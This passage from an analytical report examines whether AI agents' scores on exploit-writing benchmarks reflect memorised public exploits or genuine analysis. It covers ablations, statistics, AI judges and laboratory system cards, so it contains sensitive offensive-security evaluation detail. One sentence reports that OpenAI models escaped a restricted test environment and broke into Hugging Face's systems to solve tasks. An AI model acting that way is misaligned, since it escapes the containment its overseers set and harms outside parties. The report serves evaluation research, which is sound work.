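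GPT-5.1 Codex Max's success rate fell from 56% to 39%, and GPT-5.1 Codex's fell from 47% to 36%. Because both conditions used the same 100 flaws, the results for each flaw can be paired. These are the counts for GPT-5.1 Codex Max:

| | Triggered without the message | Not triggered without the message |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered with the message | 33 | 23 |
| Not triggered with the message | 6 | 38 |

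McNemar's test uses only the 29 flaws that the agent triggered in one condition but not the other, because the 33 it triggered in both and the 38 it triggered in neither don't help show which condition was better. If the message made no difference, each of the 29 would be equally likely to have been triggered in either condition, and a split at least as uneven as 23 to 6 would occur about 0.2% of the time. For GPT-5.1 Codex, the split was 18 to 7, which gives a p-value of 0.04.

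Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the two runs of GPT-5.1 Codex Max had used separate samples of 100 flaws each, the same success rates would have given a p-value of about 0.02. The 95% confidence interval for the paired drop of 17 percentage points is about 7 to 27 points.

Some of the 29 changes are due to chance. When Pu and colleagues repeated the original test with the message included, the agent triggered 11 flaws only the first time and seven only the second. The six flaws it triggered only without the message are therefore about what chance would produce, and chance probably explains around half of the 23 losses. The success rate without the message was only 13 points lower than in the repeat run (52%).

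The researchers also sorted the messages by how much they disclosed:

| What the message disclosed | Flaws | GPT-5.1 Codex Max, with and without the message | GPT-5.1 Codex, with and without the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a bug that anyone could trigger | 13 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 4 |
| A bug, but not how to trigger it | 79 | 44 and 29 | 38 and 28 |
| Steps for triggering the bug | 8 | 6 and 4 | 6 and 4 |

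This breakdown is some evidence that the commit messages did not work mainly as memory cues. Even an uninformative message has distinctive wording that could remind a model of a write-up or an exploit, so if that were the main effect, removing the uninformative messages should also have lowered success. It made almost no difference, whereas success fell where the messages contained useful information. With only 13 flaws in the uninformative group, though, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

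The ablation also helps to explain why GPT-5.1 Codex Max did better on flaws with detailed messages. Sorting the flaws could not show whether the messages helped or those flaws were easier. Without the messages, the model triggered 50% of the flaws whose messages had given steps and 46% of those whose messages had mentioned no bug, so the messages probably produced most of the gap.

Even this ablation doesn't fully separate recall from reasoning, because the patch can also trigger recall. A model trained on the published exploit for a kernel flaw might recognise the lines the patch changes.

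Removing tools had less consistent effects than removing the message:

| What Pu and colleagues removed | GPT-5.1 Codex Max | GPT-5.1 Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56% | 47% |
| Advice on how to approach the analysis | 50% | 46% |
| Command-line programs for configuring parts of the kernel | 46% | 50% |
| The debugger | 55% | 47% |
| The commit message | 39% | 36% |

Removing the command-line programs produced some evidence of reasoning. GPT-5.1 Codex Max had used such programs in 31 of its 56 successful PoCs, and after their removal it mostly communicated with the kernel directly. In one case, the agent had made a mistake in its own message to the kernel and used a command-line program to get around it. Without that program, it read the kernel's source code, found the mistake and corrected it. An agent that could only copy a PoC that used the program could not have done this, although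 a published exploit that communicated with the kernel directly might have helped.

### Adding information to a fixed description

Zhao and colleagues always provided the description and varied what came with it. They asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 to write PoCs for 100 web flaws, using three combinations of information that match stages of public disclosure. The first was the description alone, which is all that is available when a flaw is newly disclosed. The second added the patch, and the third also included the full source files that the patch changes, which anyone can read if the software is open source. They counted a success only if the model produced a working PoC in all three of its runs.

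After these tests, they supplied the code that connects a publicly accessible page to the flaw and then added step-by-step prompts, worked examples and feedback on failed attempts.

| What the model received | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 8% | 8% |
| Description and patch | 13% | 20% |
| Description, patch and full source files | 21% | 34% |
| Description, patch and all the relevant functions | 38% | 54% |
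| The same material with guidance and feedback | 68% | 72% |

This design is more informative about recall than removing the description is. If the description were enough for a model to recall a PoC, the model should have succeeded at the first stage. That kind of recall could therefore explain success on at most 8% of the flaws. The later gains more likely come from the additional information and help, although a patch could still trigger recall where the description did not.

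The eight successes with only a description also have a simpler explanation than recall. In three cases, the description contained explicit details of the attack. In the other five, it clearly stated the cause, such as the vulnerable component and parameter, and the software had no further defences against the attack.

The reasons for failure support the same conclusion. A PoC for a web flaw normally includes a page address and the values to send to it, so a model that remembered the PoC would already know how to reach the flaw. Yet Zhao and colleagues attributed 81% of GPT-4o's failures and 86% of DeepSeek-R1's at least partly to a lack of this information. These models evidently did not remember complete PoCs for most of the flaws on which they failed.

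GPT-4o did seem to remember general technique. Almost half of its attacks on cross-site scripting flaws, which let an attacker run scripts in another user's browser, followed one basic textbook pattern. The pattern works against a site with no filtering, and the model may have learned it from an introductory tutorial.

### More selective changes

To measure recall, researchers would ideally remove the memory cue and leave the information, or do the reverse. Each of these changes gets closer to that than deleting the whole description:

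| Change | What the agent keeps | How to read the result |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the CVE number | All the technical content | A fall suggests that the agent used the number to remember the flaw or look it up |
| Paraphrase the description | The same facts in different words | A fall suggests that memory depended on the original wording |
| Give only the type of flaw | The kind of attack to try | A fall measures the value of knowing the location and cause |
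| Give only the CVE number | A memory cue with no technical content | Details that match the real flaw suggest recall |
| Give a misleading description | False information about the flaw | Success on the real flaw suggests that the agent found it independently or remembered it |

Deleting the number is the simplest change, but it may not be enough, because a description that names a product, a version and a vulnerable function can still identify the flaw. A stricter test would also remove the product name and version, though the agent might still recognise the software from its code. AgentXploit addressed that problem by renaming parts of the code.

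A paraphrase has to preserve every useful fact. If it leaves out the name of a function, the agent might succeed less often only because the name is missing. One way to check is to test the agent with both the original and paraphrased descriptions of flaws disclosed after its training cutoff, where memory of the original wording can't have helped.

CyberGym's descriptions are paraphrases, because Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 reword the developers' commit messages. Memory of the exact original wording is therefore less likely to have helped the agents. But they did not run the tests with the original messages, so whether the rewording mattered is unknown. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested, and it may have followed its own phrasing more easily.

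It would have been useful for Fang and colleagues to test GPT-4 when it was given only the type of flaw. GPT-4 often committed to the wrong kind of attack, and a hint such as "cross-site scripting" would have prevented that without revealing where to look. If its success rate had then recovered to near 87%, poor planning would explain most of the fall. If it had stayed near 7%, the location or the details in the description must have mattered more.

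Zhao and colleagues tried giving the models only the CVE number. The models produced PoCs for the wrong software, the wrong type of flaw or the wrong method of attack, and the researchers concluded that memory had a negligible influence. However, they don't report how many flaws they tried, and a model might recognise a flaw from its description even if it can't connect the CVE number with that flaw.

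Selective changes would probably have small effects, so a study would need many flaws to detect them. It would need fewer if agents attempted the same flaws under both conditions. Suppose deleting the CVE number lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, and chance changes the outcome for 18 of every 100 flaws, as in K-REPRO's repeat run. The study would then need about 220 flaws to detect the drop with 80% power. A study comparing flaws by disclosure date would need about 390 per group to detect a similar drop.

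### Descriptions that point to the wrong flaw

Some CyberGym descriptions are unintentionally misleading. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, audited all 1,507 tasks in November 2026 and judged the materials for 338 of them (22.4%) inconsistent. They treated the flaw behind each task's original crash report as the intended one, then checked whether the description, the patch and the two versions of the program matched it.

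In 110 tasks, the description and the patch both concerned a different flaw from the one that caused the crash. One description for Perfetto, a performance-analysis tool, concerned how the program handles a function's return value, but the crash came from code that parses recorded data. In another 14, only the description was misleading. For example, the description for nDPI, a network analysis library, named a function similar to the vulnerable one.

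Ding and Wu also examined a full run in which the model GLM-5.3 had the description, no web search, and one attempt at each task. It passed CyberGym's check on 85.3% of the tasks, but the rate fell to 78.8% when they also required the PoC to trigger the intended flaw.

| Condition of the task materials | Tasks | Passed CyberGym's check | Passed by triggering the intended flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inconsistency found | 1,169 | 1,052 (90.0%) | 1,009 (86.3%) |
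| Patched version still has a flaw that fits the description | 205 | 147 (71.7%) | 126 (61.5%) |
| Description and patch both concern another flaw | 110 | 70 (63.6%) | 38 (34.5%) |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | 9 (64.3%) | 6 (42.9%) |
| Only the patch is wrong | 9 | 8 (88.9%) | 8 (88.9%) |

GLM-5.3 was far worse at triggering the intended flaw when given a description of a different one. This suggests that it used the description rather than just recognising each program and recalling a PoC for it. But a wrong description can also prompt recall of the wrong PoC, so the drop has the same two possible explanations as GPT-4's. Ding and Wu say they did not control for differences in difficulty between the groups.

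The audit found that at least 124 of CyberGym's descriptions, about 8%, point agents in the wrong direction. These errors can lower the 9.4% score of agents given a description but not the 3.5% score of agents given only the code, so the gap probably understates the value of an accurate description. At the next information level, agents also receive the crash report, which can expose the error, so part of the improvement there may come from correcting bad descriptions.

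The scores without a description may be slightly too high for a different reason. The old and patched versions of a program sometimes differ by several fixes, so a PoC can pass CyberGym's check by triggering a flaw other than the intended one. In one task involving the text-rendering library HarfBuzz, GLM-5.3 passed by triggering an unrelated flaw that developers had also fixed. An agent with no description has no specific flaw to aim for, so it may pass this way more often.

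The audit's labels are uncertain. An AI model assessed every task twice, and human experts settled the 107 cases where its two assessments differed. Reviewers rechecked 90 of the other tasks without seeing the original labels, and the researchers changed two labels as a result. Nobody has independently checked the judgements about which flaw each PoC triggered.

The most interesting cases for recall are the 38 in which GLM-5.3 was given a description of a different flaw but still passed by triggering the intended one. It may have recalled the intended flaws, or found them while reading and testing the code. Running the model on the same 110 tasks with no description would show how often it finds the intended flaw unaided, but Ding and Wu analysed only the run with descriptions.

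## Can recall be tested directly?

Direct tests can show that a model remembers something about a flaw, but no published test can rule out recall. Researchers have questioned models without giving them a target, altered the target, read transcripts for signs of copying, and graded attacks so that copied answers fail. Most results concern software repair, competition puzzles or CVE numbers, so we know little about how often agents recall complete exploits.

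### Questioning a model without a target

A model with no target program and no tools can't analyse a flaw. If it gives a correct detail that was not in the question, such as the address of the vulnerable page, it must have remembered or guessed that detail. Testers can estimate how often guesses succeed by asking the same questions about flaws disclosed after the training cutoff. If the model gets many more details right on older flaws, that is good evidence that it remembers some of them, although an agent might not use that memory during an attack.

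Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) came close to running this test in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, although they were studying exploit quality, not recall. They asked 17 models to write exploits for 68 public CVEs. Forty-six let an attacker run commands remotely, and 22 were path traversal flaws, which let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. Nobody ran the exploits. GPT-5.2 scored each one out of 26 points by comparing it with a reference exploit from Exploit-DB. Five points were for targeting, which covers details such as the right page address, parameter names and attack input.

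The table gives some of the average scores for the 46 remote-command flaws. The models had each flaw's CVE number and description, its NVD data, and any GitHub security advisory.

| Model | Total (of 26) | Targeting (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16.96 | 2.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.12 | 2.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.37 | 2.84 |
| GPT-4o | 7.09 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.58 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B after extra training | 9.38 | 1.03 |
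| GPT-5 | 4.10 | 0.35 |

A model can earn many of these points without remembering the flaw, for example by avoiding destructive commands or documenting its code. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on exploits for more than 4,500 CVEs, none of them in the test, its total rose by 2.8 points, but only 0.26 of that came from better targeting. Even the targeting score is an imperfect measure of recall, because the judge gave credit for correct details that were already in the model's instructions. A test of recall would count only details missing from the instructions.

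The same study contains a simple test of whether a CVE number prompts recall. At the lowest of six levels of information, the models received only the CVE description, and at the second they also received the number. If scores rose between these levels, the number probably prompted recall. The substantial improvement that Chen and colleagues report came at the third level, which added the NVD data. The extra information could explain that improvement without any recall.

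A low score is hard to interpret because models sometimes refuse to write exploits. In early tests, GPT-5 refused more than 82% of the requests. More than half of its 4.10 points were for including a way to verify the attack, the only criterion on which the judge could credit an answer without an exploit. GPT-5 may have known much more about these flaws than its score reflects.

A model may also remember a flaw but need a different cue to recall it. *Using LLMs for Security Advisory Investigations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, given 100 real security advisories, named the correct CVE for 94% of them. Unless the advisory or a web search supplied the number, the model must have remembered it. ChatGPT also wrote advisories from the same CVE numbers, but when asked which CVEs those advisories described, it gave the original number only 1% of the time. It evidently found it much easier to identify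 a CVE number from a description than to describe a flaw from its number.

This weakens one negative result on recall. Zhao and colleagues concluded that memory had a negligible influence after models given only a CVE number failed to produce the right PoC. But if CVE numbers are poor cues, those models could have remembered more when they saw the description or the code.

*LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (2025) also reports a negative result. Researchers asked models about 500 CVEs while supplying information about different CVEs, and the models often accepted it. The paper concludes that language models do not inherently distinguish individual CVEs. However, a model might remember the right flaw and still follow the information it was given.

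### Comparing an answer with the published one

Researchers can also let an agent work normally and then measure how closely its answer matches the published one. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for software repair, comparing agents' patches with the developers' patches on 300 tasks from SEC-bench.

Ordinary measures of text similarity work badly on patches, because a new comment or error message can make two equivalent patches look different. Shen and colleagues therefore created a measure called DiffBLEU, a weighted sum of four scores:

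- how many short sequences of code the changed lines share
- the same comparison with more weight on programming keywords
- how closely the structure of the surrounding code matches
- how closely the movement of data through that code matches

DiffBLEU ignores comments and the exact wording of messages, and it treats added and deleted lines separately. By this measure, an average of 25% of the agents' patches were extremely similar to the developers' patches. Endor Labs confirmed copying in 38 of 200 repairs for Claude Fable 5, a similar rate.

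The agents produced a larger share of these matches than the underlying models did without an agent program. Shen and colleagues suggest that agents see more of the relevant code, which may help the model remember the fix. If so, questioning a model without a target will underestimate how much it can recall when it has one.

A close match may also be a coincidence. In one task involving the image library OpenEXR, an agent added the same boundary check as the developers, in the same place, but wrote a different error message and changed a loop limit. A programmer who had never seen the original patch could have written the same check, since many flaws have one obvious fix. Comparing the agent's patches with the developers' for flaws fixed after the model's training cutoff would show how often such coincidences occur.

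The method should work better for long exploits, because writing one involves many arbitrary choices that two people would be unlikely to make in the same way. A close match would then be strong evidence of copying, but a poor match would be weaker evidence against copying, because a model can rewrite an exploit it remembers.

### Altering the target

If testers change a program so that its published exploit fails but the flaw remains, an agent has to do more than repeat the exploit. Before the test, they should run the old exploit to confirm that it fails and an adapted one to confirm that an attack is still possible. A drop in success on the altered program suggests recall, provided the changes did not also make the program harder to analyse. If success stays the same, the agent did not depend on what the testers changed.

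In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) used their tool, Evolve-CTF, to alter the code of 16 small Python competition challenges without changing what the programs do. They ran 13 model configurations five times on each version of each challenge, for a total of 1,040 attempts per type of change.

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| All names replaced | 97.3% |
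| Irrelevant comments added | 97.0% |
| Redundant conditions added | 95.1% |
| Unused functions added | 94.3% |
| Redundant loops added | 88.5% |
| All four kinds of addition combined | 64.0% |
| Names replaced and all four additions combined | 55.7% |
| Code compressed and disguised by another tool | 28.4% |

Replacing every name made almost no difference, so the agents were not relying on familiar names to recognise the challenges. But this does not rule out recall. Honarvar and colleagues checked that the original solution still worked on each altered version, so a model that remembered the solution could have reused it. The task descriptions could also have reminded a model of the original challenge.

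The large drops at the bottom of the table don't show that the agents had been relying on memory either. In 97.9% of failures, the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, the units in which models process text. Only 1.1% of failures came from wrong answers. The agents also made almost twice as many tool calls on the version with all four additions as on the original (8,776 compared with 4,440), so they were doing more work to read the same program.

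The heavily disguised version provides some evidence against the simplest kind of recall, which is memorising the secret string that agents must submit. The changes preserve the program's behaviour, so the string presumably stays the same, and a model that had memorised it could submit it without reading the code. But success fell to 28.4%. Three of the 16 challenges require little more than running a supplied script, which agents can still do when the code is disguised. If agents solved those three every time, they solved only about 12% of the rest, so they had probably not memorised most of the answers.

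Disguising code can also make flaws harder to detect. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (2025) describes how changes to layout, data handling or program flow can make models miss vulnerabilities even though the program works as before. A study of recall therefore needs a control group of flaws that were disclosed after the model's training cutoff and altered in the same way. If changing the code lowers success by 20 points on older flaws and 15 points on newer ones, lost recall probably accounts for at most about five points of the drop on older flaws.

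*AgentXploit* removes names, comments and file paths from vulnerable code, but does not claim that its evaluation is free of contamination. It also compares its system with OpenAI's Codex agent running on the same model. Because both systems could draw on the same model's memory, recall is a less likely explanation for a difference between their scores, but it could still have raised both.

A more thorough change is to move an old flaw into different code. Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the same projects and changed the surrounding code so that agents could not repeat an old patch word for word. Their benchmark has 213 repair tasks in 32 projects.

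The three best agents stopped the original crash in more than 97% of the new tasks. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 97.3% on the SEC-bench tasks under a similar check. Agents can evidently reach such scores without copying a patch exactly. The comparison doesn't show how much memory contributed to the SEC-bench score, because the two sets contain different flaws and an agent can stop a crash without repairing its cause. When Shen and colleagues also tried other crashing inputs and checked that the program still worked, the three best agents solved only about half of the tasks.

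For exploits, a similar transplant would have to change something the published exploit depends on, such as the size of an object in memory. Otherwise that exploit might still work in the new version. Even with that change, a model could recall the cause of the flaw and the general approach, so a successful attack would rule out exact copying but not partial recall.

**Planting a new flaw.** Testers can avoid published exploits by adding a flaw of their own. For the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, people wrote 63 artificial flaws by hand, 40 in C programs and 23 in Java. If nobody has published such a flaw before the test, an agent that exploits it can't be recalling the exploit. An agent that fails may lack the skill to find or exploit the flaw, so testers can't tell from a failure whether it remembers other flaws.

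Memory can still help a model find a planted flaw. A model that knows the original version of a popular library may notice that someone has deleted a check. Such memory of the codebase would not help it find a flaw that had been in the library all along. Planted flaws may also be easier to spot than natural ones because they are less subtle.

Writing flaws by hand takes a lot of work, but *CyberForge* (2026) describes a system that injects them into open-source projects to train agents. A tester could use the same approach to test recall but would have to keep the test flaws out of training data. Even then, an agent trained on many injected flaws might learn what they typically look like and score better on them than on natural flaws.

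The changes remove different amounts of useful memory:

| Change to the target | What a model could still use from memory |
|---|---|
| Replace names and comments | The whole exploit, if it does not depend on them |
| Change addresses or secret values | The method, and most of the code |
| Move the flaw into changed code | The cause of the flaw and the general approach |
| Plant a new flaw | The original codebase and general techniques |

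### Reading the transcripts

A transcript can show how an agent arrived at an exploit. The agent probably recalled the exploit if it wrote a complete attack before reading the relevant code, or used an unusual value that it never worked out. Repeated attempts and corrections suggest analysis, although an agent that partly remembered the exploit would also need them.

ExploitGym's AI judges reject runs that use a flaw other than the intended one or reproduce a known public exploit. Wang and colleagues validated two judges on 58 transcripts. Human experts had found that 30 of the attacks used the intended flaw and 28 did not. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on all 58, while Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56. In both disagreements, Claude Code accepted an attack on an unrelated flaw.

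Those errors matter for the highest score on the benchmark, because Claude Code was the only judge for Claude Mythos Preview's runs. Claude Code wrongly accepted two of the 28 attacks on other flaws, or 7%. At that rate, about five of Mythos Preview's 157 successes would have used a different flaw. This is a rough estimate from only two errors, but it suggests the judge's mistakes had little effect on the total.

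The experts did not label the transcripts for copying, and the judges may have had little to help them recognise it. Wang and colleagues gave the judges the transcript, the task materials and the files the agent had produced, but they list no known exploits among these inputs. A judge would therefore have to find or recall an exploit before it could recognise a copy.

Many runs captured the secret string but did not count as successes:

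| Model | Strings captured | Successes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

In most of the 69 rejected runs for Mythos Preview and the 90 for GPT-5.5, the agent had switched to a more useful flaw nearby, so these runs should not be read as cases of recall. Less often, an agent decided that the intended flaw was not exploitable and searched elsewhere, sometimes by feeding the program many generated inputs.

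The difference does not set an upper limit on recall either, because recall could occur in both accepted and rejected runs. An agent could remember an exploit for the intended flaw and adapt it, and the judge would accept the run if it did not recognise the exploit. The agent could also remember an exploit for another old flaw in the same program, and the judge would reject the run for using the wrong flaw.

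The rule against public exploits probably matters most for the kernel tasks taken from KernelCTF, which come with complete exploits and detailed write-ups. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 kernel tasks and Mythos Preview on 12, though these totals also include flaws from Syzbot. Agents did better on browser flaws that people had reported than on those found by Google's automated testing. Wang and colleagues attribute this to severity, since people tend to report flaws with a clearer route to an attack. Such flaws may also attract more public discussion, so recall could have contributed to the difference.

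A judge can detect recall only if it leaves a trace in the transcript. A model may produce a remembered step without mentioning where it came from, or may read the code first and then write much the same exploit it would have written without reading it. Testers could measure how often a judge misses copying by giving some agents a public exploit, removing it from the transcripts, and asking the judge to identify those runs. Even a judge that passed this test might miss subtler recall, because a model's memory of an exploit is often less complete than a copy in its instructions.

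**Success on the first attempt.** A PoC that works on the first attempt might come from memory. In the K-REPRO tests by Pu and colleagues, at most half of each model's first-attempt successes involved flaws from after the cutoff.

The results are more informative as shares of all the flaws in each period:

| Model | First-attempt successes before the cutoff | First-attempt successes after the cutoff |
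|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Codex Max | 3 of 58 (5%) | 3 of 42 (7%) |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 7 of 58 (12%) | 3 of 42 (7%) |

GPT-5.1 Codex did somewhat better on earlier flaws, as we would expect if it were recalling exploits, but GPT-5.1 Codex Max did not. Chance could easily explain both differences. Even if the cutoff had no effect on which of GPT-5.1 Codex's successes came at the first attempt, three or fewer of its ten first-attempt successes would be on flaws from after the cutoff about a third of the time.

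The successes after the cutoff show that an agent can get a PoC right on the first attempt without having seen it. The agents could also read the kernel's source code before compiling anything, so a correct first attempt was not necessarily a quick guess. Most successes took more than one attempt, with an average of 4.9 PoCs for GPT-5.1 Codex Max and 4.5 for GPT-5.1 Codex, so exact recall is unlikely to explain most of the results.

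### Making copied answers fail

Some graders change the target each time they run an exploit. *ExploitBench* does this for 41 flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. It runs each submission three times, with different memory layouts and new secret values, and gives credit only if the attack works every time. An exploit that contains a fixed memory address from a write-up should fail, because the address will be wrong in at least one run.

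The researchers found 429 submissions with fixed addresses in the main part of the study, and none of them earned credit. This shows that the check works, but 429 is not a count of recalled exploits, because the agents had guessed some addresses and obtained others by running the program. The researchers give 0x12345678, an obvious placeholder, as a typical example.

Passing the check shows that an exploit can adapt to a new memory layout, but not whether the model devised the method itself. Many browser exploits find the addresses they need while running, because browsers randomise memory in normal use. A model that remembered such an exploit could pass after changing it to fit the grader. The randomised target values that Jang and colleagues used in their kernel tests have the same limitation.

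The researchers claim only that the grader does not reward exact copying. A negative result is also hard to interpret, because an agent might fail by repeating an old exploit unchanged or by devising a new one that works in only two of the three runs.

Claude Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 flaws, and the pace of those attacks is some further evidence that it was not reciting complete exploits. It typically gained its first useful control over the engine's memory within about 40 turns, each consisting of some reasoning and one tool call, and completed the attack after 110 to 200. Reciting a complete exploit should have taken far fewer turns. But the model could still have remembered the order of the main steps and spent most of those turns making them work.

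### Preventing agents from looking up the answer

None of these tests of memory is reliable if the agent can look up the exploit during the run. The training cutoff limits only what the model learned in training, so an agent with internet access can look up a flaw disclosed after the cutoff as easily as an older one.

Suppose an agent can exploit 40% of flaws by analysis and 70% when it has a published exploit. If it remembers the exploits for all the older flaws and has no internet access, it will succeed on 70% of those and 40% of the newer ones. If it can look up exploits for the newer flaws online, it will succeed on 70% of both groups. A researcher who saw only the equal success rates might conclude that the agent did not use recall.

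Lookups also undermine the other direct tests. A model that names the right vulnerable page may have found the answer in a search result. A transcript may show an agent writing an unfamiliar exploit with little analysis because it has just read one. Randomised memory layouts do not help, since an agent can find a method online as easily as remember one.

Testers can control what an agent looks up more easily than what it remembers, because they can block network access and record every request. In ExploitGym, agents could reach only approved sites for installing software and building V8. For K-REPRO, Pu and colleagues blocked internet access and told the agents not to search for PoCs. Testers also need to check the test environment, because a project's version history or test files may contain a later fix or an input that triggers the flaw.

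Restrictions can fail, so testers also need to examine the records after each run. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested internally on the benchmark escaped an environment with limited internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to try to solve the tasks.

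## Have AI laboratories and government institutes used these designs?

AI laboratories and government institutes have used parts of these designs, but their main published results on exploitation do not show how much recall contributed. Anthropic has tested models on flaws from after their training cutoffs, and it runs a test in which the model gets no description of the flaw. However, it did not split its September 2026 exploitation results by disclosure date or by whether a public exploit existed, and neither did the US government's AI testing centre in its July 2026 results.

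Anthropic's September results appear in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the predecessor of the model it released in November. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported the company's test on smart contracts, programs that hold and transfer money on a blockchain. The US body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) summarises a test that the research group Epoch AI ran on unreleased Firefox fixes.

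| Test and tester | What the model received | Flaws from after the cutoff | Protection against recall or copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, Anthropic | Vulnerable program and patch | None | Grader changes the memory layout |
| OSS-Fuzz, Anthropic | A way to feed inputs to the program, with no clues about a flaw | Not stated | None described |
| Firefox 147, Anthropic | Inputs that crash the browser's JavaScript engine | None | None described |
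| ExploitGym, Anthropic | Source code and an input that triggers the flaw | None | New secret string, and an AI judge |
| SCONE-bench, Anthropic | A smart contract | All 12 | Choice of recent attacks |
| ExploitBench, CAISI | Vulnerable program and patch | Not reported separately | CAISI's own version of the benchmark |
| CTF-Archive, CAISI | Competition challenges | Not reported separately | None described |
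| Firefox releases, Epoch AI | The browser and all public information up to release day | All | Choice of unreleased fixes, and an offline test environment |

None of these tests compares flaws that have a public exploit with flaws that don't, or compares results on the same flaws with and without a description. The table is based on the cyber results in Anthropic's card and CAISI's assessment, and on the accounts of the SCONE-bench and Epoch AI tests. It doesn't cover Google DeepMind's safety reports, the detailed cyber results in OpenAI's latest system card, or the full reports of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), so those organizations may have made such comparisons.

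### Why an old cutoff check does not cover a new model

A laboratory that runs CyberGym on a new model can't rely on Wang and colleagues' cutoff comparison, which covered four models from 2025. A newer model may have seen more of the flaws in training and may also be better at remembering them.

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai announced the model in August 2026, 16 months after CyberGym's newest flaw was disclosed, so its training data probably covers the whole period in which the benchmark's flaws were disclosed. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed no significant drop, but we can infer very little from that about how GLM-5.3 reached its score.

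Anthropic has dropped CyberGym from its system cards because it is saturated, meaning models score too high for it to measure differences between them. The replacements, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, are harder but no better suited to a cutoff comparison. Developers had patched all the flaws in both by 22 May, when Cheng and colleagues described the benchmarks, and Mythos 5.1 has a training cutoff of June 2026. Anthropic therefore had no flaws patched after the cutoff to use for comparison.

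For the older Claude Mythos Preview, it may have been possible to compare results on flaws from before and after its cutoff. Cheng and colleagues included it in their smart-contract test and give 1 January 2026 as the latest cutoff among the models tested. Some ExploitBench or ExploitGym flaws may date from the months after that, though perhaps too few to be useful.

Anyone attempting this would have to check each flaw's date. Epoch AI describes all 41 ExploitBench flaws as reported in 2024 or later, but Cheng and colleagues discuss an exploit for one of them, CVE-2023-6702, whose number dates from 2023. The discrepancy would not matter for a model with a 2026 cutoff, but it could put the flaw in the wrong group for a model with a cutoff around the end of 2023.

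Protections in the grader still work on new models. ExploitBench changes the memory layout, so an exact copy of a known exploit fails whichever model wrote it, and the tester does not need to know the model's training cutoff or the date of the flaw.

### What Anthropic's system card leaves open

In ExploitBench, Mythos 5.1 achieved full code execution in 222 of 410 runs (54%). It made five ordinary attempts at each flaw and five in which the test program prompted it to continue if it stopped early. The model had the patch in every run, but remembering an exploit could still have helped, and the card has no breakdown that would show whether it did.

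Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test comes closer to a zero-day setting. It uses 228 open-source projects with about 830 entry points, which are places where a testing tool can feed input to a program. The model gets no information about any particular flaw and has to find one and build as strong an attack as it can. A memory error earns 0.2 points, and taking control of what the program does next earns the full point.

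| Model | Trials in which it found a flaw | Full scores |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 |

Recall could explain more of the first column than the second. Google's automated testing service has produced a crashing input for each of these targets, and a model that remembered one could earn 0.2 points. To earn a full point, the model would also have to know how to turn the crash into control of the program, and people rarely publish how to do that for an ordinary bug in a small library.

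The card doesn't make clear whether the programs still contained the known flaws. It describes them as "fully patched" but also describes the entry points as having known crashing inputs. If developers had fixed all the known flaws, a remembered input would no longer work, and the models would have found unfixed memory errors in almost four-fifths of trials. That rate seems very high for software that Google tests continuously. The programs may still have contained the known flaws, in which case recall could have contributed to the successes.

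Claude Opus 4.6 found the crashes used in the Firefox 147 test, and Mozilla fixed the flaws in Firefox 148, released in February 2026. The flaws were new to the models of that time, but their fixes had been public for about four months by Mythos 5.1's training cutoff. Mythos 5.1 built a working exploit in 245 of 250 trials (98%), compared with 221 for Mythos 5 and 131 for Opus 5.

The 250 trials also involve fewer than 250 separate problems. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 categories and ran five trials for each, telling the model which category to start from. But the model could survey the other crashes and choose the most useful one. If it repeatedly chose the same easy flaw, or remembered a write-up of just one flaw, that could account for many successes.

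For ExploitGym, each model judged its own exploits. Mythos 5.1 was not one of the two judges that Wang and colleagues had validated. The card mentions only a check that the exploit used the intended flaw, not one for copying. A model that has memorised an exploit might be good at recognising its own copy, but it might also accept its own exploits too readily. Nobody has published a test of either possibility.

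### Smart contracts attacked after the cutoff

Anthropic developed SCONE-bench in 2025 with its Fellows Program and the research training programme MATS. The model being tested looks for a vulnerability in a smart contract and writes an exploit that takes the contract's money in a local simulation. Its score is the dollar value of the money it takes, at the exchange rate on the day the contract was attacked in real life.

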